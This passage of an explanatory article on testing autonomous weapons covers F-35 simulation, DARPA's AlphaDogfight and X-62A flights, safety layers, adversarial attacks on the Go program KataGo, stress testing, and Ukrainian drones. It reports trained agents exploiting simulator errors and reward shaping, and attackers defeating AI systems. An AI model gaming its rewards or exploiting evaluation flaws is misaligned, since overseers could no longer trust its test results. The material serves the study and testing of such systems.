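A digital twin, which engineers keep matched to the real system, is supposed to avoid this drift. An F-35's twin might include the wear on that particular aircraft's stealth coating, but someone would have to measure the coating's effect. The test office reported in 2025 that none of the services had measured any F-35 variant's radar cross-section in flight since the operational test. Pilots have also under-reported in-flight resets of their mission systems, and the maintenance system doesn't log these resets automatically. Without complete records, engineers can't check whether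 a model's avionics fail as often as the real ones.

In December 2025, GAO recommended digital twins and earlier, repeated testing. It had found that the Pentagon's policies largely left these practices out of the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. The plans of the programmes it examined left them out too. All of its recommendations were still open in March 2026. The Pentagon expected to revise its testing policy by the end of that year, while the Army and Navy were aiming for the end of 2027.

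The Navy rejected the recommendation that test plans include agreements on how to get continuing feedback from users. It proposed instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to the groups that plan tests. User involvement may matter more than the digital twins in working out what users can expect from a weapon. An operator at a planning meeting can point out that nobody has tested the weapon the way the crew will use it, but under the Navy's proposal operators would attend only if the programme manager invited them.

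A programme that has a simulator may also cut back on flying. The F-35 programme planned to flight-test later software less and rely instead on Lockheed Martin's laboratories and simulations. In 2021 the test office reported that the plan had not worked, because these could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or the number and complexity of targets. Live flights would have been needed anyway to validate the simulations. Partly for this reason, the 2025 review calls for better instruments on the ranges. It also calls for more airspace.

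### What carries over to an autonomous weapon

Testers of an autonomous weapon could use much of the JSE's procedure: comparing each component with live data, checking the components together, ranking the faults, and accrediting the simulator for one stated use. They would face the same uncertainty about enemy equipment, and would also need to repeat the validation whenever the software changed enough to affect the result.

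The main difference from testing an autonomous weapon is that human pilots in the JSE looked at their displays and decided whether to shoot, though everything around them was simulated. A pilot who sees something odd can wait, look again or ask another pilot. In an autonomous weapon, the software makes the decision, so the simulator has to give it the kind of data its sensors would provide in combat.

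What a simulation can test depends on where the simulated data enter the software. The simplest method is to bypass the camera and send the software a message that there is a tank at certain coordinates. This is enough to test navigation, or whether the weapon turns back at the edge of its assigned area. It cannot show whether the weapon can tell a tank from a lorry, because the message already identifies the object as a tank. To test that, the simulator must produce the infrared image, with blur, noise and dust, and the classifier must interpret it.

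People can't judge by eye whether such images are realistic enough. A pilot would recognise a lorry in a fairly crude picture, but a classifier may depend on fine textures, and a person would never notice errors in those. Testers would need to pair real images with simulated ones of the same scenes and compare the classifier's outputs. If it is 90 per cent confident about the real lorry and 60 per cent confident about the simulated one, the simulated images are not yet realistic enough.

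Autonomous weapons are easier to test than the F-35 in one respect, because testers don't need pilots in the simulator and so aren't limited to 64 trials. A small munition with one camera and a short list of targets also needs far fewer models than a fighter. But its makers would have much less money to check those models than the F-35 programme, whose total cost O'Toole put at $2 trillion. In its 2025 review, the test office recommended that the Pentagon invest in a credible synthetic range where autonomous systems' actual hardware and software could run under realistic conditions. If several programmes shared such a range, they wouldn't each have to build one, but testers would still have to compare each weapon's sensors separately with live data.

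## AI fighter pilots: from simulation to a real aircraft

The F-35 trials kept human pilots in the cockpit and simulated everything around them. The Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), run by the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tried replacing the pilot with software. It trained software agents to dogfight in simulation, then let them fly a modified F-16 with people on board, so it could compare their behaviour in simulation with their behaviour in the air. The agents acted without waiting for a person's approval, as an autonomous weapon does, but they were not autonomous weapons because they used only simulated weapons.

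### The AlphaDogfight contest

Before the main ACE programme, DARPA held a contest to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation and wrote practice opponents for the eight competing teams. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), written by the contest's organisers, describes two rounds against those opponents, a scrimmage between the teams, and a three-day final in August 2020.

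The rules appear in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, an account by Lockheed Martin's team. Two simulated F-16s fought for up to five minutes. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the centre line. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

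(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

so an attack from 500 feet did damage twice as fast as one from 1,750. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor known as the hard deck. If time ran out, the fight was a draw.

Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed 16–4 in the final with fast, accurate head-on attacks. Its agent then beat an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Banger never fired a shot, and the agent had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs. Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course.

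Five fights are too few to show that Heron's agent could beat the pilot consistently. By the formula in the worked example, winning all five is compatible with losing up to 45 per cent of fights against the same pilot. The agent's results against other programs are much better evidence of consistency, though only in that simulator.

### What made it easier for the software

The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and heading of both aircraft. A real fighter has to estimate its opponent's position from imperfect sensors, and small errors would have mattered. At 3,000 feet, the cone extends only about 52 feet to either side of the centre line, so an agent whose information was wrong by 60 feet could miss even with perfect aim. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect information was unrealistic.

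Aviation Week's *DARPA* lists other simplifications. Since the cone replaced the gun, nobody had to teach an agent when to pull the trigger. The simulation also left out the safety rules that pilots follow in training, which forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and restrict head-on gunshots. Both sides routinely broke these limits, but Banger said that his training made him uncomfortable doing so and that the agent exploited this. The rules would not apply in a war, so it is debatable whether this advantage was unfair. Another simplification helped Banger, who sat in an ordinary chair and did not have to endure the strong forces of hard turns.

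The scoring also favoured recklessness, because a win with almost no health left counted the same as a win with no damage. Lockheed's agent usually lost to Heron's in the first head-on exchange, and the winner often had only a little health left. In a real aircraft, that tactic would mean flying straight into gunfire and relying on taking slightly less damage than the opponent. Lockheed's team argued that its own agent would be more suitable where self-preservation mattered. The team had an interest in saying so, having lost the final, but it is a fair criticism of the scoring.

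Banger could learn during the fights and the agents could not, an advantage that an enemy would also have. In earlier rounds, Heron's agent had hit the hard deck in almost half of its defensive situations. Banger took the last fight to low altitude, apparently hoping that the agent would do so again, but Heron had fixed the fault by then.

### How an agent learns to dogfight

The teams' most successful agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. In Lockheed's system, a neural network received the state of both aircraft 50 times a second and set the throttle and control surfaces. Its choices were more or less random at first. Over an enormous number of simulated fights, the training program adjusted the network's parameters to make actions more likely if they had led to high scores. Heron's agent trained on at least four billion examples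 in about five weeks, fighting a league of 102 other agents.

Early in training, an agent almost never gets its opponent into a one-degree cone, so it would learn very little from a reward for damage alone. Lockheed's engineers used a technique called reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for pointing at the opponent and getting behind it, and penalties for flying too low. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping can encourage unintended behaviour, because an agent may find a way to collect the smaller rewards without fighting well.

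Other training choices can also have side effects. For part of training, Lockheed's team gave both aircraft ten times their normal health so that fights would last longer and provide more shooting practice. In the final, the agent tended to break off close attacks to get a better position for the next exchange, but often there was no next exchange. The team suspected that the agent had learned this habit from the longer training fights.

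### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the simulator, whether or not it would work in the air. Suppose a simulator underestimates how much speed an F-16 loses in a very hard turn. Agents that turn very hard will win more simulated fights, so training will make such turns more common. A real F-16 flying the same way would end up slow and easy to hit.

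This makes simulator errors more harmful than the missing dust was for the tank-hunting munition, whose software did not seek out dusty tracks. A trained agent can learn to steer towards situations that the simulator gets wrong, so an error affecting 1 per cent of possible manoeuvres might influence most of its fights. As with the dust, further tests in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

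After the contest, Col. Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE at the time, told The Next Web (2020) that the winning agent could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that gave it an advantage. He had noticed some peculiar behaviour in the fights but did not claim to have found such an artifact.

Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth when it ran on a different type of graphics processor. Over the 15,000 decisions in a five-minute fight, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and retrained the agent with fewer decimal places. An autonomous weapon may therefore behave differently from the tested system even if the code is identical, so testers also need to run the code on the computer that the weapon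 will carry.

### Better models and varied physics

Correcting the flight model against measurements from real flights leaves fewer errors for an agent to exploit, but the agent may still learn to exploit those that remain. AlphaDogfight's model was already more detailed than those in most earlier research on training agents to dogfight.

Engineers can also vary the physics between simulated fights, a method called domain randomisation. They might make the aircraft slightly heavier, increase its drag, delay its response to commands, or add noise to its sensor readings. A tactic that depends on one exact value for drag will fail in most of these fights, so training discourages it. If the real aircraft's behaviour falls within the range of variations, the agent will already have trained on something similar.

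Choosing the range is difficult because one that is too narrow may exclude the real aircraft, while one that is too wide may lead the agent to learn a cautious style that suits no aircraft particularly well. And engineers can vary only what they have modelled. Lockheed's team listed domain randomisation as future work. For the contest, it had only added random noise to some starting positions, so that the agent would not become too specialised in the ones it expected to face.

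### From simulated fights to real flights

DARPA originally planned to test the agents on small drones before putting them in a full-size aircraft. According to I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, DARPA skipped the drones and saved a year or more by using the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. A safety pilot on board could take over from the agent. Four developers, including Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory, flew different agents on it.

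The first flights pitted the agents against simulated opponents. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, Javorsek's successor at ACE, told DARPA (2023) that there were no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives an example. Pilots found that the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to the distance to its target. Engineers added this limit to the agent's training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately.

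A more accurate model of the aerodynamics might not have prevented this. If a simulator does not penalise near-collisions, rushing at the opponent can be a good way to win even when the simulator models every force on the aircraft correctly. The pilots noticed that the agent had not learned to avoid near-collisions, but an uncrewed weapon would have nobody on board to notice, so testers would have to look for such behaviour in the recorded data.

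In 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. During these dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI agent.

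That is encouraging, since dogfighting is one of the riskier uses of experimental software. But the statement covers only the dogfights, and we can't tell from it whether the aircraft's automatic protections ever activated. The statement is also weak evidence that a safety pilot could have prevented a collision. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft were little more than a second from meeting, so a pilot would have had to recognise a dangerous approach well before then.

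Kohler's account shows that the agent could fly close to another aircraft without alarming its safety pilots. It does not report how often the agent won or list the ways the real flights differed from simulation, and a commander deciding whether to use such an agent would want to know both.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. This was sensible for an experimental system, because each flight could reveal a problem for engineers to fix before the next. But the flights are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, because there were few of them and the early ones are at best indirect evidence about the final version.

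### A separate safety layer

Another remedy is to limit the damage the agent can do when it makes a bad decision. A safety layer is separate software that checks or alters the agent's commands before they take effect. Calspan, a contractor on the X-62A, says that the aircraft's original flight computer keeps running alongside the experimental system, and that if the aircraft detects unsafe commands, it can disconnect the experimental system. The Air Force Research Laboratory says these protections let engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours.

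Disconnecting the agent ends whatever it was doing. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual safety layer called Guardrails. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a preset escape manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. If the predicted turn stays well within the limits, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the software blends in more of the escape manoeuvre. A number λ sets the blend, from 0 when the pilot has full control to 1 when the escape manoeuvre replaces the pilot's commands.

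The team tried Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, over five flights and 14 test scenarios. A human pilot gave the commands instead of a learned agent. In one test the software had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to leave that band, and in others he tried to cross a boundary on the map. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary, but it exceeded a limit of 4 g (four times the force of gravity) by fractions of a g because it responded to each command after a short delay.

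The overshoot was harmless, but it illustrates a limitation of the method. Guardrails' mathematical guarantee that the aircraft will stay safe applies to a simplified model of the aircraft. In effect, the safety layer contains a small simulator, which can be wrong like any other. Engineers can allow for errors they have measured by setting the limit slightly below the real one.

An autonomous weapon could use a safety layer to stay inside its assigned area, like the fence on the tank-hunting munition. Its user would then need to know less about how the agent behaves near the boundary. But the layer would not stop the weapon from attacking the wrong target inside the area, since a munition diving on a tractor can stay within every limit on altitude, position and g-force.

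### Did pilots trust the agents the right amount?

ACE aimed partly to increase pilots' trust in software. Javorsek told Aviation Week that he would consider the contest a success if it had convinced even a couple of pilots that Heron's agent was making smart decisions. This standard measures how persuasive the agent was, and a pilot impressed by its perfect aim in a simulator might expect too much of it in an aircraft with ordinary sensors. Banger's conclusion was more specific. He was comfortable with the agent's fine control and its ability to score kills.

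The Air Force's Test Pilot School set out to measure more carefully how far pilots would trust an agent to dogfight while the pilots managed the wider battle. Defence Connect reported that the school had held a simulator event and was planning "trust-calibration" flights on the X-62A.

A pilot's trust in an agent is well calibrated if the pilot's expectations of it are reliable. To measure this, researchers could ask pilots beforehand how often they expect to have to intervene, then count how often they do. Pilots never had to intervene in the 2023 dogfights, so a pilot who expected to take over in every third fight would have been too pessimistic. But pilots could not conclude from those fights that they would never have to intervene with the next version of the software, or with an agent that had to find its own opponent.

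### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI-controlled mock dogfights like those of 2023 as routine, and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Sensors will matter more in that kind of combat, because an agent cannot respond to an aircraft that its radar has missed.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a military test pilot, noted that the X-62A lacked real sensors and that its tests had not included contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force Test Center has since reported that an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft in a 2026 test campaign called HAVE HEAT. The agent made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed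 with live sensors*. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempted intercepts. The campaign did not establish how the agent would cope with an opponent using decoys.

Another project, Have Remy, tested whether agents trained to evade missiles in simulation could do the same on the X-62A. Team members told Aerospace America that their method had transferred successfully to real flight. According to The Aviationist (2026), Lockheed said that engineers could develop and test updates in hours and send them to the aircraft "with confidence that the system would perform as expected". Both claims come from the developers. Fast updates help them correct the simulator soon after a problem appears, but leave less time for anyone else to check the new version.

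The Air Force's main project for putting such software into service is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone that flies alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force hopes to field at least 1,000, for missions including strikes, reconnaissance and acting as decoys. The two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, both began flying in 2025. Anduril emphasised that its drone was semi-autonomous from the first flight, according to Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*.

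By February 2026, both prototypes could run autonomy software from other companies, according to *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (Air Force Times, 2026). General Atomics said that its drone had accurately followed commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours. That ability is necessary, but it is much easier to test than whether the drone would choose the right target for itself. In October, the Air Force showed that an F-22 pilot could direct a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). If a person selects each target, these drones count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and don't need the two senior reviews.

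The drones' first large exercise was to be Emerald Flag. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described it as a new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. A large exercise can reveal problems that a one-on-one dogfight cannot, such as a drone turning across a friendly fighter's path or a pilot being too busy to supervise the drone.

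The Air Force wants to move software easily between different drones. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme's acquisition, said that this would let it deploy the best algorithms quickly, whichever company had written them. The common interface lets a drone and its software exchange data, but it does not make the two prototypes turn, accelerate or respond to commands in the same way. An agent that learned to fly one could fly the other too aggressively, so testers would have to repeat at least some of the simulated and live flights before a pilot could rely on the earlier results.

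## Go programs and trained opponents: testing against an adversary who adapts

AlphaDogfight measured how often each agent beat a set of opponents. An enemy would instead study one agent, look for a situation it handles badly, and steer every fight into that situation. The Pentagon's directive calls for testing against adversaries who adapt in this way. Some of the clearest evidence of what such adversaries can do comes from the board game Go. Go programs aren't weapons, but researchers can play thousands of games against them and always know who won.

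### How an average can hide a weakness

By the formula in the worked example, 3,000 flights without a failure support an upper limit of one failure in 1,000. A weapon could meet that limit and still fail every time in one situation that came up on fewer than one flight in 1,000. An enemy who discovered that situation and could create it on 95 per cent of flights would raise the failure rate to 95 per cent.

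Game programs usually train by self-play, in which a program plays copies of itself and learns from the results. This should remove weaknesses that a copy can find and exploit, but a copy shares the program's misjudgements and may miss others. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examined this in Connect Four and Chomp, games small enough for a computer to work out perfect play. Programs sometimes won training games from positions they would have lost against perfect play, because their copies missed the right reply. A program that learns from such results will overrate those positions. The paper covers only two small games, but it shows how a program can become very strong and still be vulnerable to an opponent who plays differently.

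### Training an opponent for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

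Their attacker started with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones as the attacker improved. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies when planning its moves, but the researchers did not use the network's internal parameters. During a game, the attacker could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

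The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after using about 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired version, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. It built a small group of stones, let KataGo surround the group with a ring, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo often missed several chances to save its stones. The attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. More search helped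 KataGo somewhat, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring, too late to be a useful warning. A weapon that relied on its classifier's confidence to recognise unfamiliar situations could have the same problem.

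Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, without further training, on two other strong programs, and it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. People were much better at transferring the method. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games on a public server, with no help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. By contrast, when the world's strongest professional played KataGo in 2026, the organisers gave him two stones and extra time to make the match roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

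Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the ring before. Years of ordinary use are weak evidence that a system has no such fault, because ordinary users aren't looking for one. The trick also worked against other Go programs, so an enemy might similarly develop one against a captured or commercially available weapon and teach it to soldiers facing a different system.

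### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which an opponent was building a ring. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against such versions, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

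Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One of them alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The percentages are the share of games that attackers won, followed by the number of positions the defending program searched per move:

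| Defence | Earlier attackers | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings | 0% | 91% at 512 and 65% at 4,096 (December 2023 version); 56% at 65,536 (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Low single figures | One won 81% at 512 but only 4% at 4,096; another won 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 | 78% at 65,536 |

Most of the new attackers still used a ring, but of a different size or with different stones inside it. People found these variations no harder to defend against. The retrained programs seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule that a surrounded ring is in danger. One attacker found a new method, which made KataGo give away two stones for no reason and then lose a much larger fight.

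The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network was not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they could not rule out a weakness in deep learning more generally.

These results are now old, but no later Go program appears to have withstood newly trained attackers. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed the two types of network and cut the original attacker's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent in games that began with a ring already on the board. The mixed network is better at reading rings, but the attacker had trained against KataGo rather than the new network, and the earlier defences had also done well against attackers that could not adapt.

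Research on other systems has found much the same pattern:

- *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a new opponent against agents produced by several methods. Agents that had trained against a varied league of opponents, as Heron's did for AlphaDogfight, were generally harder to exploit than one that had trained alone. The new opponent still learned to beat all of them more than half the time.
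- In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), a trained adversary took away some of the moves available to self-play agents, mostly in simplified forms of poker. Its advantage over removing moves at random grew from 2.2 times in a small game to 4.8 times in a much larger one. A simulation that jams a weapon at random moments could therefore greatly underestimate an enemy who chooses the moment.
- *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut an attacker's success rate from 91 to 16 per cent, but a new attacker then found a different weak point.

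### Searching for likely failures

Testers can use the same idea before an enemy does. In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the simulated surroundings and learns to make the system fail. Unlike the attack on KataGo, it looks for the *most likely* way to fail, because a munition that goes wrong only when several rare events coincide is of less concern.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the procedure. Applied to the invented tank-hunting munition, it would work like this:

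1. The search program chooses the next small change in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind, a puff of smoke or a lorry turning off the road.
2. The simulator applies the change, and the munition's software responds.
3. The simulator reports how probable the change was and whether the munition has failed.
4. The search program receives a score, and over many runs it learns to choose changes that lead to higher scores.

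The score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, with a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable route to a failure scores best. If two independent events, each with a probability of one in 10, together cause a wrong attack, that route has a probability of one in 100 and scores −4.6. A route that needs a single one-in-1,000 event scores −6.9, so the search ranks the first route higher.

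*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using this method on a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of airliners and other aircraft about impending collisions. The search found several categories of near collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X did worse than the existing system, and the results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X. The same kind of comparison could help testers find situations where a munition's new software fails but the old version does not.

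A search may keep finding variations of a single failure. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an alternative called MADRID, which looks for varied situations that expose an agent's weaknesses. Its results would be better suited to a user's guide to the weapon's faults.

### Making rare events common

A search can find a failure without showing how often it will happen. To estimate the frequency, testers can use importance sampling, in which they simulate rare events far more often than they occur and then correct the results for the difference. The worked example used a simple form of this, with extra missions over villages.

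Suppose a bus passes between the munition and its target on one flight in 1,000, and the munition then hits the bus 20 per cent of the time. The true rate of this failure is one in 5,000 flights. If testers flew 1,000 simulated missions with realistic traffic, they would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no such failure.

Instead, they put the bus in 500 of the 1,000 flights and see it hit 100 times. The bus is now 500 times as common as in reality, so each of these failures counts for only 1/500 of a failure:

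100 × (0.001 / 0.5) = 0.2 failures per 1,000 flights, or one in 5,000.

To estimate the rate this precisely with realistic traffic, they would have needed more than 500,000 flights.

The correction gives more weight to flights without the bus, so each counts about double. A single failure among those 500 flights would raise the estimate from 0.2 failures per 1,000 flights to about 2.2. Even if none of them fails, the upper limit on the rate of other failures is still 6 per 1,000, which is 30 times the rate at which the munition hits buses. The test therefore estimates the risk the testers anticipated much better than it estimates other risks.

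In a real simulation, many things change from moment to moment, and testers have to multiply together the corrections for all of them. Over a long run, the product can become so large or small that a few runs dominate the result. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem for self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They used data on how people drive to train simulated drivers to create dangerous situations. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, the researchers removed the long stretches when everyone behaved as expected and kept moments that demanded action, such as a driver running a red light.

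Feng and colleagues then tested a real automated car on highway and urban tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They report that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the results, meaning that the corrected crash rate is right on average for traffic that behaves like the traffic in their data. Because the other vehicles were not physically there, the test could not show whether the car's cameras would have recognised them.

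Weapons testers could use this method for weather, civilian traffic and equipment faults, if they have data on how often each occurs. It works much less well for enemy actions, because an enemy doesn't choose tactics with a fixed probability. Before 2022, Go players hardly ever beat KataGo with a ring. If testers had found the weakness and weighted it by how often it came up in ordinary games, it would have looked negligible. For anything an enemy can do on purpose, users need to know how often the weapon fails when the enemy does it.

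### Marines in a cardboard box

A search can only try actions that its simulator includes. This does not limit a search in Go, where a player can only place a stone or pass and a simulated game is the same as a real one, but it does in war, which has no fixed list of moves.

*Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) describes an example from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst. Engineers in a DARPA programme called Squad X had developed a system to detect people and, according to Business Insider, spent six days improving it with a team of Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot carrying the system, in the middle of a traffic circle, without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked along disguised as a fir tree. Although the pair under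 the box were giggling and anyone watching would have noticed the Marines, they fooled the system easily.

This was an informal game, and Scharre's account relies on someone who was there, so it does not provide a detection rate. The system was a sensor, not a weapon. But the Marines fooled it without a copy of the software or computers to train an opponent. They only had to realise that it had learned to recognise people walking. A stress-testing program that could vary the Marines' speed, route and clothing would never have produced a cardboard box unless a programmer had put one in the simulator.

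Testers can partly make up for this by giving real soldiers the actual sensor and a day to fool it, then adding whatever works to the simulator. They can then run the search on variations of those tricks, such as boxes of every size, at every distance and in every light. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) similarly called for more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians, since a search that exploits a crude model may find failures that could never happen on a road.

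### What repairs are worth

Repairs made KataGo harder to attack, although new attackers kept finding ways to beat it. After nine rounds of retraining, one new attacker could reliably beat KataGo only at shallower search depths, and further training did not help it. The original attacker had quickly learned to beat much deeper searches. Wang and colleagues thought that with far more of this retraining, attacking KataGo might eventually take too many resources to be practical.

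An attacker in a laboratory can lose a million games of Go without harm, but an army that tries an ineffective decoy may lose a tank. It may also see only a few attacks, and have to guess why the munition chose one vehicle over another. However, Tseng and colleagues trained some successful attackers with about 5 per cent of the computing used to train the Go program they beat, and a cardboard box costs almost nothing. Testers should therefore look first for tricks that require little money or computing, since an enemy is likely to try these soonest and fixing the weaknesses they exploit can make the biggest difference.

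Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any attack that stays the same. A military that notices a new attack, and can retrain and retest its munitions within days, may stay ahead of an enemy who needs weeks to invent another.

A user would benefit from knowing how hard the testers tried to defeat the weapon, as well as how often it failed. For the invented munition, testers might report that soldiers with no inside knowledge fooled it on 2 of 40 attempts, but that engineers with a copy of the software found, in three weeks, a pattern of netting that fooled it on 30 of 40. A commander who learned that the enemy had recovered an unexploded munition would then know to plan for the higher failure rate within about a month.

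## Autonomous drones in Ukraine: test results and combat

The war in Ukraine makes it possible to compare how drones performed in trials with how they perform against an enemy who keeps changing tactics. Nearly all the drones involved are not autonomous weapons, because a person chooses the target. But many can finish an attack after losing contact with that person. The operator must then rely on earlier expectations of how the drone will behave, as the user of an autonomous weapon does from launch.

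### What the drones do by themselves

Russian jamming often cuts a drone's radio link shortly before impact, so many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. The operator marks a vehicle on the video feed, and the software then tracks it and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this to Business Insider, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. He said that all the systems now deployed keep people significantly involved, especially in choosing targets. The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet attack drone communicates through a Starlink terminal, whose antenna can lose the satellites in a steep dive.

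The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself. It also found that guidance for the last stretch of the flight raised the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine.

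CSIS based this figure on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Crews with guided drones may also differ from other crews in skill or in the targets they attack. The figure measures how often drones hit whatever the operator marked. If the operator mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry, target lock makes the drone more likely to hit the ambulance.

Claims of greater autonomy are harder to confirm. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it would search for and identify the target on its own. If it then attacked without approval, it would be an autonomous weapon. The same article mentions AI selecting and recognising targets in footage of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines. This is hard to reconcile with the CSIS finding, unless the article and CSIS use "select" differently or practice has changed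 since the CSIS interviews.

Other reports concern navigation. In December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer TENCORE had tried an AI navigation system for ground robots on a combat mission. The headline called it a world first, which would be difficult to verify. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia has begun using Koshchei, a reconnaissance drone with AI and obstacle avoidance.

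### The HX-2: 17 out of 17, then 5 out of 14

The HX-2, made by the German company Helsing, is a 12-kilogram loitering munition with a claimed range of up to 100 kilometres. An operator authorises each strike. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reported that the drone scored 17 hits in 17 launches in a secret German trial in October 2025. Helsing (2026) said that it consistently achieved hit rates at or very close to 100 per cent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

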